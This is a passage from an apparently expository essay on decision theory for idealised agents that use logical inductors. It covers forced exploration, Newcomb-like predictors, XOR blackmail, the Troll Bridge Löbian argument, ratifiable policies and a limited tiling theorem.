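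Slow feedback also causes a problem for the proof that exploration at rate 1/n goes on forever. The proof uses a trader that sells shares in "the agent explores on round n" for about 1/n dollars each. If exploration ever stopped, this trader would collect money without limit. But *a difficulty with density zero exploration* points out that this assumes the trader soon learns the results. Suppose the result of round n arrives only on round 2n. A trader that sells every round has more and more unsettled sales, each of which could cost it nearly a dollar, so its possible losses are unlimited. If it waits for each result before selling again, it sells on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and collects about two dollars in all. Neither strategy exploits the market, so the proof fails.

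The weighted schedule also helps here because it keeps the price at 0.1/k or more on the powers of two. These amounts add up without limit, so the patient trader does profit if exploration stops. The author later withdrew the objection for cases where the results arrive within a known delay that is quick to compute.

A falling rate also makes individual estimates less reliable, because the inductor divides by a price that falls with it. At a constant rate of one percent, an error that shrinks to zero still does so after the division, but at a rate of 1/n it may not. The argument from the trader's profits limits systematic error over the rounds on which the agent takes the action, but it doesn't guarantee that the estimate is accurate on any given round.

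### The price of bad actions

Suppose the estimates are already correct and the inferior action loses 0.5 each time. Over a million rounds, an agent that explores at a constant one percent takes it about 10,000 times and loses about 5,000. An agent that explores with probability 1/n in round n takes it about 14 times and loses about 7. Over a trillion rounds, the first agent loses about 5 billion and the second about 14.

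This comparison leaves out the time the agent spends being wrong. If a wealthy trader makes the better action look worse, and ruining that trader takes ten explorations, the agent loses 0.5 on nearly every round until then. An agent exploring at one percent takes about 1,000 rounds to explore ten times and loses about 500 along the way. At 1/n, it takes about 12,400 rounds and loses about 6,200. Over the full million rounds, the constant rate now loses slightly less in total, about 5,500. Over ten million rounds it loses about 50,000, while the falling rate still loses only about 6,200. If the trader could survive 100 explorations, an agent exploring at one percent would need about 10,000 rounds to ruin it, while one exploring at 1/n would need more than 10⁴³.

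All these figures assume that the agent can recover from a bad action. Garrabrant notes that taking a bad action with probability ε could be disastrous for an agent that makes many different decisions. *Density zero exploration* considers the extreme case of an action that destroys all value forever if the agent takes it even once. The agent must then never take this action, which conflicts with the requirement that it never stop exploring.

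If explorations are independent and each round before the disaster is worth 1, an agent that explores at a constant one percent has a 37 percent chance of avoiding the action for 100 rounds and less than one chance in 20,000 of avoiding it for 1,000. On average, it gets about 99 safe rounds. If it instead explores at rate 1/n from round 2 onwards, its chance of still being safe after N rounds is exactly 1/N, and it averages only about 14 safe rounds in the first million. This schedule lost about 1/700 as much as the constant rate when mistakes were recoverable, but it does worse here because its rate stays above one percent until round 100. Starting it at a lower rate would only delay the disaster. The agent has a chance of never taking the action only if its exploration probabilities have a finite sum. If it explores with probability 2⁻ⁿ in round n, that chance is about 29 percent, but the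 wealthy trader can then keep its false price forever.

The problem is harder still because, as *musings on exploration* points out, the standard set-up gives each round its own utility. If an action on round 5 ruins every later round, the damage does not appear in U₅, the only utility the basic rule considers on that round. The rule could therefore choose the action even without exploring.

A comment on that post suggests treating each round as a different agent. An agent with a brain of size 10¹⁰⁰⁰ can simulate one of size 10⁹⁹⁹ facing the same choice and learn from its mistakes, so simpler agents do most of the exploring, and few of them explore disastrously. This helps if each agent faces its decision once, in a world of its own. The post's author replies that an agent making many decisions would learn faster this way but not explore any less, because the standard rule still makes it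 explore infinitely often.

The author would rather have the agent explore only when it expects the information to be worth the loss and does not expect an irreversible result. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment by its simplicity, already explores for information in this way. But Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter found that badly chosen starting beliefs can make AIXI nearly certain that any departure from some fixed list of actions leads to hell. It then follows the list forever and never finds out whether the belief is true, which is the original problem again. The author suggests that the agent ask a human to choose whenever it suspects a trap, and expects safer evidence to reveal most dangers, as small nuclear tests reveal what a full arsenal would do. Another commenter doubts that this always works, because some physical dangers may show up only in an equally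 dangerous experiment.

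## Decision problems in which exploration misleads the agent

Forced exploration can mislead an agent even when every action is safe to try. The agent uses what happens when it takes an action unexpectedly to estimate what would happen if it chose that action. Garrabrant points out that an exploring agent can take any action either because the action has the highest estimate or because the exploration clause requires it. The consequences can differ. The two ways may need different amounts of computing time. More importantly, a chosen action is easier to predict than an explored one. The inductor can't foresee exploration, so anything in the environment that relies on predictions only as good as the inductor's responds to the agent's usual behaviour even when the agent is exploring.

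### A predictor that knows only what the agent knows

The standard example of an environment that responds to predictions is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person can take an opaque box, or take both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. But people who take only the opaque box get $1,000,000, while people who take both get $1,000.

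Garrabrant's version keeps the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills and adds a larger reward for being expected to take the five:

Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 · Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1000.

The predictor here is the agent's own inductor, so it knows exactly as much as the agent does. The payoffs at the two extremes are:

| Inductor's prediction | Agent takes the five | Agent takes the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of the five | 0.105 | 0.110 |
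| Certain of the ten | 0.005 | 0.010 |

An agent that always takes the five gets 0.105 per round. If it takes the ten once while the inductor still predicts the five, it gets 0.110 on that round. An agent that always takes the ten gets 0.010 per round. If the agent takes the five on a fraction q of rounds and the inductor predicts this correctly, its average payoff is (10 + 95q) / 1000, which is highest when it always takes the five.

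Suppose the agent starts with the best habit, taking the five, and explores the ten on one percent of rounds. The price of "Aₙ = 5" is then about 0.99, so the five pays 0.104 and the ten pays 0.109 when the agent explores it. The agent can look up this price before it acts, and the price is the same whichever bill it takes, because the inductor cannot predict which rounds are exploration rounds. If the price is p, the estimates therefore approach 0.005 + 0.1p for the five and 0.010 + 0.1p for the ten, which puts the ten ahead by 0.005 at every price.

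So the agent starts choosing the ten. The inductor learns to expect this, and p falls to about 0.01. The agent now gets 0.011 on ordinary rounds and 0.006 when it explores the five, which confirms that the ten is better. It has lost about nine tenths of its income and has the worst habit that the exploration clause allows. Its estimates are accurate for the single rounds it tests, but it never tests a lasting change of habit.

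Garrabrant expects the same failure in the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. Say each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. If the agent usually cooperates, the opponent still cooperates when the agent defects at random, so the agent gets 3 instead of 2. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to predict this and defects too, and both end up with 1.

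A much stronger predictor that foresaw every exploration would remove the difficulty. Taking the five would then yield 0.105 and taking the ten 0.010, even on exploration rounds, so the agent would learn to take the five. With a weak predictor, the agent would have to explore in a way the predictor could foresee, an approach *Predictable Exploration* considers.

### Judging an action by the times it was explored

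Decision theorists distinguish two ways of evaluating an action. Evidential decision theory asks what the agent should expect on learning that it takes the action, and causal decision theory asks what the action would bring about. The basic rule, combined with exploration, is the evidential rule for logical inductors, known as LIEDT. Its causal counterpart, LICDT, estimates the utility of an action given that the agent takes it *while exploring*:

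Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a and the agent explores on round n).

The idea comes from randomised trials. If chance determines the action, nothing that happened earlier should be correlated with it, so any difference in the results should be due to the action.

In the usual comparison, both rules explore when the sentence "my price today is below ε" is true. As before, the inductor can't predict when this will happen. On those occasions, the agent takes the action it least expects to take while exploring. If there are k actions, it therefore takes each one with a long-run frequency of at least ε/k.

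In Newcomb's problem, LIEDT learns to take two boxes when the predictor uses the agent's own inductor. It can see the prediction, so its action gives it no further information about what the predictor expects. The names would suggest instead that LIEDT takes one box and LICDT takes two.

LICDT fails in XOR blackmail, a problem that causal decision theory is supposed to get right. On each round, there is a one percent chance of a disaster that costs the agent 2. A blackmailer can predict both the disaster and the agent. It sends a letter demanding a payment of 1 if either the disaster has struck or the agent would pay on receiving the letter, but not both. Paying does not prevent the disaster.

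Suppose the letter arrives and the agent explores. If it pays, there has been no disaster, and it loses 1. If it refuses, the disaster has struck, and it loses 2. LICDT learns both facts correctly and so decides to pay. An agent that always pays gets a letter on every round without a disaster, so it loses an average of 0.99 + 0.02 = 1.01 per round. An agent that always refuses gets a letter only when the disaster has struck, and it loses an average of 0.02. By exploring after the letter has come, LICDT learns that paying goes together with the absence of a disaster, but not that its habit of paying causes most of the letters.

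LIEDT and LICDT are more alike than their names suggest. Both appear to take one box when the predictor is perfect and two when it knows no more than the agent. Both also appear to pay a perfect blackmailer and refuse a fallible one. LIEDT ignores correlations with a weak predictor because it already knows its own habits. LICDT treats a strong predictor's response as an effect of the action because the response depends on the action even when the agent chooses at random. If each action always yields the same utility, and that utility differs between actions, both rules provably learn the best action and take it except when they explore.

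The form of exploration also matters. Suppose the agent takes any action whose probability falls below one percent, as Garrabrant's agent does, and faces a blackmailer in a setting where disasters happen only once in a million rounds. If the agent paid on one percent of all rounds, the blackmailer would send nearly all its letters because the agent pays. On opening a letter, the agent would be about 99.99 percent sure that it was going to pay. The probability of refusing would then be below one percent, so the exploration clause would make it refuse. The agent therefore can't pay that often, and on most rounds the blackmailer foresees a refusal and sends nothing. This result is good, but the agent refuses because it is too sure that it will pay.

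The same clause does harm in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor fills the large box only if the agent, on seeing it full, would take that box alone. So whenever the agent sees the large box full, it takes only that box. If it kept seeing full boxes, its probability of taking one box in this situation would rise towards 1, but the clause stops that probability from staying above 0.99. The agent therefore sees only a limited number of full boxes, and after that the large box is always empty, because the predictor foresees that the clause would make the agent take both.

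### Ratifiable policies

Predictors also cause trouble for agents that don't use logical induction. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study agents that keep a running estimate of the reward for each action and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. The environments can respond both to the agent's action and to its policy, meaning its probability of taking each action.

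One example is a driverless car that drives cautiously on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random. If other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, they treat the car the same on both, and caution may look best. But once many driverless cars are on the road and other drivers know that they are always cautious, those drivers may cut them off more often, an effect the random trial does not measure.

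A policy is ratifiable if every action it sometimes takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. In Garrabrant's problem, always taking the five is not ratifiable, because under that policy the ten would pay 0.110 and the five pays 0.105. Always taking the ten is ratifiable, because the five would then pay 0.005 and the ten pays 0.010. Ratifiability compares actions while holding the policy fixed, so a ratifiable policy can earn less than one that is not ratifiable, as it does here.

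Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's policy converges, the limit must be ratifiable. The theorem assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate and that the probability of taking an action with the highest estimate approaches 1. Common learning methods meet the first condition if they explore forever, use suitable learning rates, and face an environment whose responses vary continuously with the policy. If the limit were not ratifiable, some action would be better than one the agent keeps taking, and the estimates would eventually reflect this, as happened when Garrabrant's agent moved to the ten.

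In this version of Newcomb's problem, always taking one box pays 10 on average and always taking two pays 5. Taking two boxes is still the only ratifiable policy, since the second box adds 5 whatever the predictor has done. A learner that satisfies the conditions therefore cannot converge to always taking one box.

This conclusion depends on endless exploration. Without it, Bell and colleagues can prove only that all actions taken with positive probability in the limit are equally good. Always taking the same action satisfies this condition, so a learner that starts with one box and never tries two can keep its 10, although nothing guarantees that it will start that way. Removing exploration would therefore permit the better policy here, but it would also let a learner always take the five-dollar bill instead of the ten in the ordinary 5-and-10 problem.

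A ratifiable policy can be optimal, as in Death in Damascus, where a person chooses between two cities and Death goes to the one where he predicts the person will be. Choosing each city half the time is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. But a learner that takes the option with the highest estimated value, apart from a shrinking amount of exploration, can't settle on this policy, because at any given time it strongly favours one city. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem in which a learner that mixes its actions more smoothly fails to converge. Philosophers still disagree about whether a rational decision has to be ratifiable.

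### A troll that punishes exploration

In the problems so far, the environment responds to what the agent does or is likely to do. Troll Bridge is harsher because the troll responds to *why* the agent acts. Troll Bridge is not fair in the sense used earlier.

In the version of the troll bridge problem for logical inductors in *musings on exploration*, the agent gets 0.5 for staying on its side of a river and 1 for crossing the bridge by choice, which is always safe. If the agent crosses because its exploration clause fired, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

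LICDT never chooses to cross. It considers only crossings made while exploring, which all end in an explosion, so its estimate for crossing is 0. LIEDT's behavior can depend on where it starts. If it begins by staying, its only crossings are explorations, so it goes on staying. If it begins by crossing, explores on one percent of rounds and crosses on half of those, then 99 of every 99.5 crossings are safe. The average payoff from crossing is then about 0.995, and experience gives it no reason to stop. A cautious agent therefore holds a spurious counterfactual that exploration confirms, whereas exploration would have removed it in the ordinary 5-and-10 problem.

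*Musings on exploration* argues that this is an unfair objection to exploration, because a troll can target almost any method of learning about uncertain options. Some methods add a bonus to an option's estimated value for the information that trying it would bring, and the troll can blow up the bridge whenever that bonus is large. A person might be no safer if the troll blew up the bridge whenever they thought of trying something unusual. Because controlled experiments are a basic way of learning what causes what, *musings on exploration* holds that an agent shouldn't have to perform optimally when the environment punishes it for experimenting.

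Thompson sampling at first seemed to the author an exception. It draws a hypothesis at random according to its probability and takes the best action under that hypothesis. A commenter objected that this is still randomisation, and the author agreed that a troll could punish the agent for crossing when crossing does not have the highest overall estimate.

### The Löbian argument for staying

A learner without logic can get past this troll if it starts out confident enough. An agent that reasons about its own program faces a harder problem, which Sam Eisenstat discovered while looking for a definition of "what would happen if" for mathematical statements. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents an early version without a troll. One action pays 5, and a risky one pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes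 the risky action only if it can prove that it pays 10. But Peano arithmetic proves that the risky action would pay 0, so the agent takes the 5.

*Troll Bridge* turns this into a story about a troll who blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", such as unsound logic. A safe crossing pays 10, staying pays 0 and an explosion costs 10. In the version for agents with probabilities, the agent gives probability zero to anything its logic refutes and follows these rules:

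- If the probability of crossing is zero, cross.
- If the probability of staying is zero, stay.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility, and stay if they are equal.

The first two rules are a form of the chicken rule. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule. Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the utility is −10". The argument uses Löb's theorem, like the earlier one about the five-dollar bill.

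1. Suppose that the agent's logic proves C.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent is certain of what its logic proves. If it gave crossing any positive probability, it would expect −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it would stay.
4. It must therefore have crossed because of the first rule.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
6. So if the logic proves C, then C is true. The logic can carry out this reasoning itself.
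7. By Löb's theorem, the logic proves C.

The agent then expects −10 from crossing, so it doesn't cross. In the 5-and-10 problem, the chicken rule blocked the spurious proof because taking the ten pays 10. Here the rule would make the agent cross, but the troll would then make the prediction of −10 come true.

The size of the loss hardly matters. If an explosion lost the agent only a millionth of a unit, an agent weighing the risk would cross unless it thought an explosion almost certain. This agent still doesn't cross, because it has a proof that crossing ends in an explosion. If its logic is consistent, the first rule never applies, so the troll would have had no reason to blow up the bridge.

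*Troll Bridge* extends the argument to agents that explore at random. If an exploring agent has proved that crossing on some round is bad, it won't choose to cross on that round. If it crosses anyway, either it is exploring or the logic is inconsistent, and the troll punishes crossing in both cases. So a proof that crossing is bad would again make crossing bad. The post also claims, without giving the full proof, that an exploring agent with a logical inductor eventually stops crossing. It might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then stop when it finds the argument.

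### Whether refusing is a mistake

The first reply to *Troll Bridge* defends the agent that acts only on proof. Such an agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea, which amounts to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that, so the bridge would blow up if the agent crossed, and the agent is right not to cross. *pitfalls with proofs* gives a similar argument for an agent called Rob. If Rob crossed despite a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, he would be inconsistent, and that would cause the explosion.

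Abram Demski, who wrote *Troll Bridge*, accepts this description of the reasoning but is not convinced that the reasoning is sane. He agrees that an agent limited to proofs can't be expected to cross a bridge whose safety depends on the consistency of its own logic, but he objects to the agent's certainty about the explosion. Someone considering a chess move should work out what it leads to before judging whether only a fool would make it. Otherwise a player who finds a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate might reject it, reasoning that only bad players give up their queen and that a bad player would bungle the rest, even though the move looks foolish only because the player has already decided against it.

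If experience shows that sacrifices usually fail, the chess player has some reason to be wary of this one. The mistake is to treat the decision to make the move as further evidence that the later moves will be bad. The probabilistic agent at the bridge makes a mistake of this kind. It has no separate reason to think that crossing is foolish, and it could have treated the chance of an inconsistency as a small risk.

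*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* attributes the error to the direction of the reasoning. The result of the proof search determines whether the agent crosses, but the argument infers the result of the search from the crossing, and the inconsistency of the logic from that result. An outside observer who sees the agent cross can validly reason this way. An agent deciding what to do needs to know what crossing would cause, which it cannot learn from this kind of inference.

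### A modified inductor that crosses

The Löbian argument works only if a proof can change the agent's action. If the agent might cross even after seeing a proof of C, step 3 fails, and so does the rest of the argument.

The standard construction of a logical inductor seems to give proofs this power because of how it limits traders' losses. It scales down a trader's orders when the trader could lose more than its budget. Buying shares in a sentence that is already proved carries no risk, so the limit doesn't apply. A trader with a small budget can therefore wait for the proof and then place an order large enough to outweigh all the others. This moves the price to match the proof, and the agent acts on that price.

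If this analysis is right, it also affects Garrabrant's original example, in which a wealthy trader keeps the agent taking the five-dollar bill. Once there is a proof that taking the ten pays 1, a small trader can bet on it without limit and overwhelm the wealthy one. The argument that some inductors lead the agent to take the five would then not work as stated for the standard construction. The order in which proofs appear might still lead the agent to take either bill, but this is a conjecture.

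A modified inductor limits how many shares a trader can trade at once, based on how much money the trader would have left in the worst case. Its designer then adds a wealthy trader to support crossing. In the version where a safe crossing pays 1, an explosion 0 and staying 0.5, this trader buys contracts on crossing whenever their price falls below 51 cents, and will spend all its money to keep the price above 50.5 cents. As long as it is richer than its opponents, crossing looks better than staying.

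Most of the trader's bets make money. With exploration at one percent, split evenly between crossing and staying, the agent crosses by choice on about 99 rounds in 100, and each time a contract bought at 51 cents gains 49 cents. On about one round in 200, the agent crosses because of exploration and the contract loses 51 cents. When exploration makes the agent stay, the contract is void. The traders betting against crossing therefore tend to lose their money. Even if a proof of C appeared, none of them could trade enough shares to make the agent act on it. A proof of C therefore no longer makes C true, so the Löbian argument can't produce one.

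The modified market is not strictly a logical inductor, because a fast trader that increases its bets quickly enough can exploit the delay between a proof and the full adjustment of the price. Its designer nevertheless claims that every theorem in *Logical Induction* still holds for it. The designer also has to choose the wealthy trader and give it enough money in advance, and the trader should not start betting until the estimate for staying is accurate. The argument assumes that news of safe crossings and explosions arrives without bias. It also relies on a conjecture that a gambler with favourable odds and a large enough fortune will very probably never fall behind its opponent. The agent crosses only because the designer funded a trader with the right belief, so the outcome still depends on which trader is rich, as it does in Garrabrant's example, where a rich trader sustained the wrong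 belief.

Demski finds this solution unprincipled. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he argues that an agent's prices should normally follow proofs as closely as possible, because a trader can profit from any gap. No general principle of good reasoning favours a looser connection. The modified inductor has to "hang loose in this one case", and improving its response to proofs would make its decision worse. He still thinks the approach is worth pursuing if someone can find a principled reason for the looser connection.

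### Separating "what if I do" from "given that I do"

Demski himself proposes giving the agent separate estimates of what would happen if it took each action, rather than calculating them as conditional expectations. These estimates would have to agree with the conditional expectations in situations that actually arise, but could differ from them in hypothetical ones.

At the bridge, both kinds of estimate might be 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. Now suppose, as the Löbian argument does, that the logic proves C. The conditional estimate for crossing drops to −10, but the separate estimate can stay at 10. If it does, the agent crosses because crossing still looks best, the troll leaves it alone, and the utility is 10. So the supposed proof does not make C true, Löb's theorem does not apply, and the conditional estimate never actually drops.

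A troll could instead punish any agent whose two estimates differ. Demski does not count this as a real version of the problem. In the original, the agent seems able to cross safely. The new troll would punish every agent that does not reason by conditional expectations, and agents that do reason that way refuse to cross, so no agent could succeed.

He had not constructed such estimates when he made the proposal, and the obvious attempts have trouble learning. Consider a perfect predictor that puts 10 in an opaque box if the agent will take only that box, while a second box holds 1. Suppose the agent believes that taking both boxes always brings 1 more than taking one. If it takes one box and gets 10, it concludes that it would have got 11 by taking both. A trader that correctly predicted 10 for one box and 1 for two gets no credit for the second prediction. The trader probably loses the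 money it bet on that prediction, because the agent's belief sets the price of an outcome that nobody observes.

This would not happen with ordinary conditional contracts, since a bet on taking both boxes is void when the agent takes one. But their prices respond to proofs in the way that causes the trouble at the bridge. Demski wants contracts that are void when their condition is false but whose prices need not follow a proof of "if the agent crosses, the bridge explodes". He thinks an agent using them would probably still need the chicken rule. That might be harmless, because the agent could also cross for the right reason, which would block step 4 of the Löbian argument.

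## A tiling theorem that needs no exploration

Demski had no general way to construct separate estimates of what each action would lead to, but an agent can calculate them in the special case where its utility is a known function of its actions, given as a program that accepts any sequence of actions. The agent can find the utility of an action it didn't take by putting that action into the sequence and running the program, so it can learn that an action is bad without taking it.

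Diffractor, a pseudonymous researcher, published a tiling theorem for this case in 2018 and credited it to "Sam", who is probably Sam Eisenstat. Under certain conditions, an agent with a logical inductor comes to expect that its own choices over the next few days will be at least as good as those of any fast program. The theorem covers few of the rewrites an agent might seriously consider. Its proof still helps show why harder cases are difficult, because several steps need assumptions that fail there.

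### Utility as a function of actions

Each day the agent takes one of two actions, 0 or 1. A utility function U assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the whole infinite sequence of actions. U has to be computable. It also has to be continuous, meaning that the most the remaining actions can change the utility shrinks to zero as one reads more of the sequence. Otherwise no finite calculation could estimate U.

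The 5-and-10 problem fits this pattern if later days count for less. With the ten still worth 1, the five still worth 0.5, and the days weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, an agent that always takes the ten gets a total of 1, and one that always takes the five gets 0.5.

Garrabrant's wealthy trader can no longer keep the agent taking the five. The agent now values the ten by estimating what U returns for a sequence that includes it, and the deductive process eventually computes that value whatever the agent did. A trader that holds the price too low loses money, as it would by betting on any other false claim about a program's output.

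Let h be the list of actions the agent has taken so far, and let A stand for whatever its own program does from then on. On day n the agent compares two estimates,

Eₙ U(h, 0, A) and Eₙ U(h, 1, A),

and takes the action with the higher one, or action 0 if they are equal. Neither estimate is conditional on the agent's taking the action, so nothing has to be divided by a small probability. This matters even more for plans that last several days. If an agent departed from its usual action on one day in a hundred, a particular run of five departures would have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, and an estimate conditional on that run would be very unstable.

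The theorem needs a small change to the inductor. Traders have to bet on sentences about the history that actually happened, and after 20 days there are more than a million possible histories. The agent's past actions depend on the inductor's prices, which a fast trader may not have time to recompute, so the trader might not be able to write down the right sentence. The modified inductor therefore gives every trader the list of past actions each day.

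### Rescaling the stakes

Because U is continuous, the agent's remaining choices matter less and less. In the 5-and-10 example, taking the five lowers U by about 0.0005 on day 10 and by about 0.0000005 on day 20. The theorems about logical inductors only guarantee that errors shrink to zero, and here the stakes do too. An agent that always took the five would therefore satisfy the claim that its own choices look as good as a rival's, up to a vanishing error.

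The solution is to magnify the differences as the days go by. Let δ(n) be a limit, which a fast program can compute, on how much the actions from day n onwards can change U. For any sequence s that begins with the history h, define

V(s) = (U(s) − U(h, A) + δ(n)) / 2δ(n).

This compares s with what the agent would do by itself. The result lies between 0 and 1, and the agent's own course scores 0.5. In the example, δ(n) can be 2⁻ⁿ. If the agent would take the ten every day, taking the five today scores 0.25, whether today is day 10 or day 1,000. If the agent would take the five today and the ten every day afterwards, taking the ten today scores 0.75.

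Rescaling never changes which of two sequences is better, so the agent can use V in place of U in its decision rule. (Diffractor's formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would make the agent prefer the worse action, so this is presumably a slip.)

### The theorem and its proof

Let B be a rival, a fast program that names an action b(n) for each day n. Let c be a fixed number of days. The theorem's conclusion is that, for every such rival,

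Eₙ V(h, A) ≳ Eₙ V(h, b(n), ..., b(n+c), A).

The sign ≳ means that the left side is at least as large as the right, up to a shortfall that shrinks to zero as n grows. The right side is the estimate for letting B choose from day n to day n + c and then taking back control. Since the agent's own course scores 0.5, no rival's plan can keep scoring noticeably more than 0.5.

The theorem assumes that the agent's estimates fit together in a certain way. Take the real history and change any of its last c actions, which gives at most 2ᶜ versions, or eight if c is 3. For each version h′, the assumption is that

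Eₙ V(h′, A) ≈ the larger of Eₙ V(h′, 0, A) and Eₙ V(h′, 1, A),

where the rescaling now uses what the agent would do after h′. The estimate for "I do whatever I do" has to match the estimate for the best action the agent can name. The gap between the two must also shrink at least as fast as some limit that a fast program can compute.

The proof extends the rival's plan by one day at a time.

1. Consider letting B choose for one day only. By the assumption, the estimate for the agent's own course matches the estimate for the better of the two named actions. B's action is one of those two, so its estimate can't be higher.
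2. Now suppose the conclusion holds for plans that follow B up to day n + k, and let m = n + k + 1 be the day on which the agent takes back control. By the self-trust theorem for logical inductors, today's estimate for this plan matches today's expectation of the estimate that the agent will have on day m.
3. By day m, B's actions belong to the past. They form one of the altered histories that the assumption covers, so the day-m estimate for the agent's own course matches the estimate for the better named action.
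4. B's action for day m is again one of the two. On day m, following B for one more day therefore looks no better than taking back control at once.
5. By self-trust again, the same holds today: following B up to day m looks no better than following it up to the day before. By step 2's supposition, that looks no better than never following B at all.

Repeating steps 2 to 5 eventually makes the altered stretch of history longer than c. Suppose the rival always takes the five and the agent would always take the ten. Following the rival for one, two and three days then scores 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, compared with 0.5 for never following it.

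The agent judges one later decision at a time, and self-trust connects its later estimate to its present one. It never has to prove that its later decisions will be good in general, which is the step where the Löbian obstacle stopped agents that act only on proof.

The proof needs a bound on the rate of convergence between steps 3 and 5, because on day n the agent has to expect two later estimates to be close together. Without the bound, the agent can't tell how close they will be on any particular day. The proof also needs a bound when the agent replaces "whatever B does on day m" with the action itself, a 0 or a 1. For this replacement, Diffractor argues that the inductor must already satisfy such a bound. If the prices of the two descriptions of the same sequence differed by 1/n on every day n, a trader could keep buying the cheaper and selling the dearer, and its profits would grow like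 ln n, without limit. Diffractor admits not having checked this argument rigorously.

### Rivals the agent can simulate

The proof works only if the agent can write out the actions of the rival, B, in advance as a list of zeros and ones. B must therefore be a fast program whose choices depend only on things the agent can quickly predict. They can't depend on the inductor's future prices, for example, because the agent doesn't know those prices yet. The proof can also fail to cover a B that reacts to its environment, since the agent would have to simulate the environment to know what B will do.

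This excludes most of the interesting successors. An agent considering a rewrite usually wants to know whether to adopt a program about as capable as itself, such as one with the same inductor but a different decision rule. The theorem covers only rivals whose behavior the agent can already predict, and they take over for a fixed number of days before the agent resumes control. Diffractor thinks this avoids nearly all of the hard parts of tiling.

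### Choosing well after an unfamiliar past

The assumption about estimates is easiest to defend for the real history. Suppose the estimate for "whatever I do" is 0.4 and the estimate for the action the agent is about to take is 0.6. The agent will take that action, so the two sequences are the same and have equal utility. A trader can buy at 0.4, sell at 0.6 and gain 0.2. In most ordinary environments, logical inductors should therefore learn to keep the two estimates close together.

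The assumption is more demanding for altered histories. Suppose the agent has always taken the ten and is considering a rival plan that takes the five for three days. To evaluate the plan, it must estimate how well it would choose on the fourth day, after a past that its own rule would never have produced. The theorem assumes that the agent treats its later self in that situation as still picking the best action it can name, which is a form of off-policy competence. Being able to recompute U gives the agent information about the actions, but the proof does not show that its beliefs about its later choices will also be sound.

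Some environments break the assumption even for the real history. For example, an environment could run a copy of the agent's program to predict its action, then give a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for the other. The agent always gets 0. When it reviews past days, it always finds that the other action would have given 1, so it keeps shifting towards whichever action it has been neglecting. Eventually it gives each action a probability of about one half and estimates that each is worth 0.5. But its estimate for "I take some action" is 0, because it has learned that it always gets 0. The assumption requires these estimates to match.

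*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, Diffractor's follow-up, treats the same example as a game of matching pennies, in which the agent loses whenever a powerful predictor correctly guesses its choice. An agent that estimates utility conditional on its own action avoids this problem. It expects 0 from heads, 0 from tails and 0 from choosing at all, so its estimates agree. A commenter adds that an ideal Bayesian learner would also avoid the problem, since it would come to believe that its choice causes the predictor's response.

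The payoffs in this game depend only on the agent's actions. Another commenter therefore suggests that if utility is defined as a function of action sequences, there is no need to also assume that the environment is fair. Diffractor disagrees, because the environment may contain a fixed predictor of one particular decision rule. Any program that produced the same sequence would get the same payoff, but the agent's own choice always loses.

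In such an environment the agent would be right to replace itself. The copy inside the environment doesn't change when the agent rewrites its own code, so a successor that always chose heads would win on about half the days, while the original never wins. A theorem that the agent trusts itself would be false here, so it needs an assumption that excludes this case.

### Predictors and causal reasoning

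The copy of the agent inside that environment is an example of a more general limitation. Feeding a different action into U does not change any prediction of the agent that U contains. The agent therefore reasons as if its predictors' beliefs would stay the same whatever action it picked, which makes it a causal decision theorist.

This gives the desired behavior on some problems. The agent takes the ten in the 5-and-10 problem. It learns to cross the bridge in *Troll Bridge*, because it can rerun earlier rounds with crossing as its action. It also refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, because when it reruns a round in which it paid, it finds that refusing would have left it richer by the amount of the payment. LICDT, which judges actions by the times the agent explored them, gets XOR blackmail wrong.

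The agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because in every past round the second box would have added $1,000 to whatever the predictor had put in the first. Exploration caused a similar failure in Garrabrant's version with a weak predictor, but this agent never explores, and it fails because of how U is defined. The agent also fails at counterlogical mugging, where a predictor asks for money after a calculation comes out one way. If the calculation had come out the other way, the predictor would have given a prize, but only to an agent that pays when asked.

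The form of the utility function largely determines which decision theory the agent follows. If utility is a single unknown number, as in Garrabrant's set-up, the agent has to condition on its own action, so it reasons evidentially. If utility is a function of the agent's whole policy, a predictor's response can change with the policy, and the result resembles updateless decision theory. The restricted theorem covers neither case, so it leaves out most of the decision problems where tiling is hard.

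### Why trust does not extend to long plans

The number c has to stay fixed as n grows. It can't increase so that on day n the agent trusts itself for the next n or n² days, because each extra day adds altered histories on which the estimates have to agree. Covering all of them for a 30-day plan would take about a billion conditions. The proof only needs the histories that fast rivals would produce, but their number still grows with the length of the plan.

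Each condition holds only in the limit, and some may take far longer than others to become accurate. Suppose one new condition arrives each day and the kth takes 2ᵏ days to become approximately true. By day one million, only the first 19 are approximately true, but an agent would need a million of them to trust itself for as many days ahead as it has already run.

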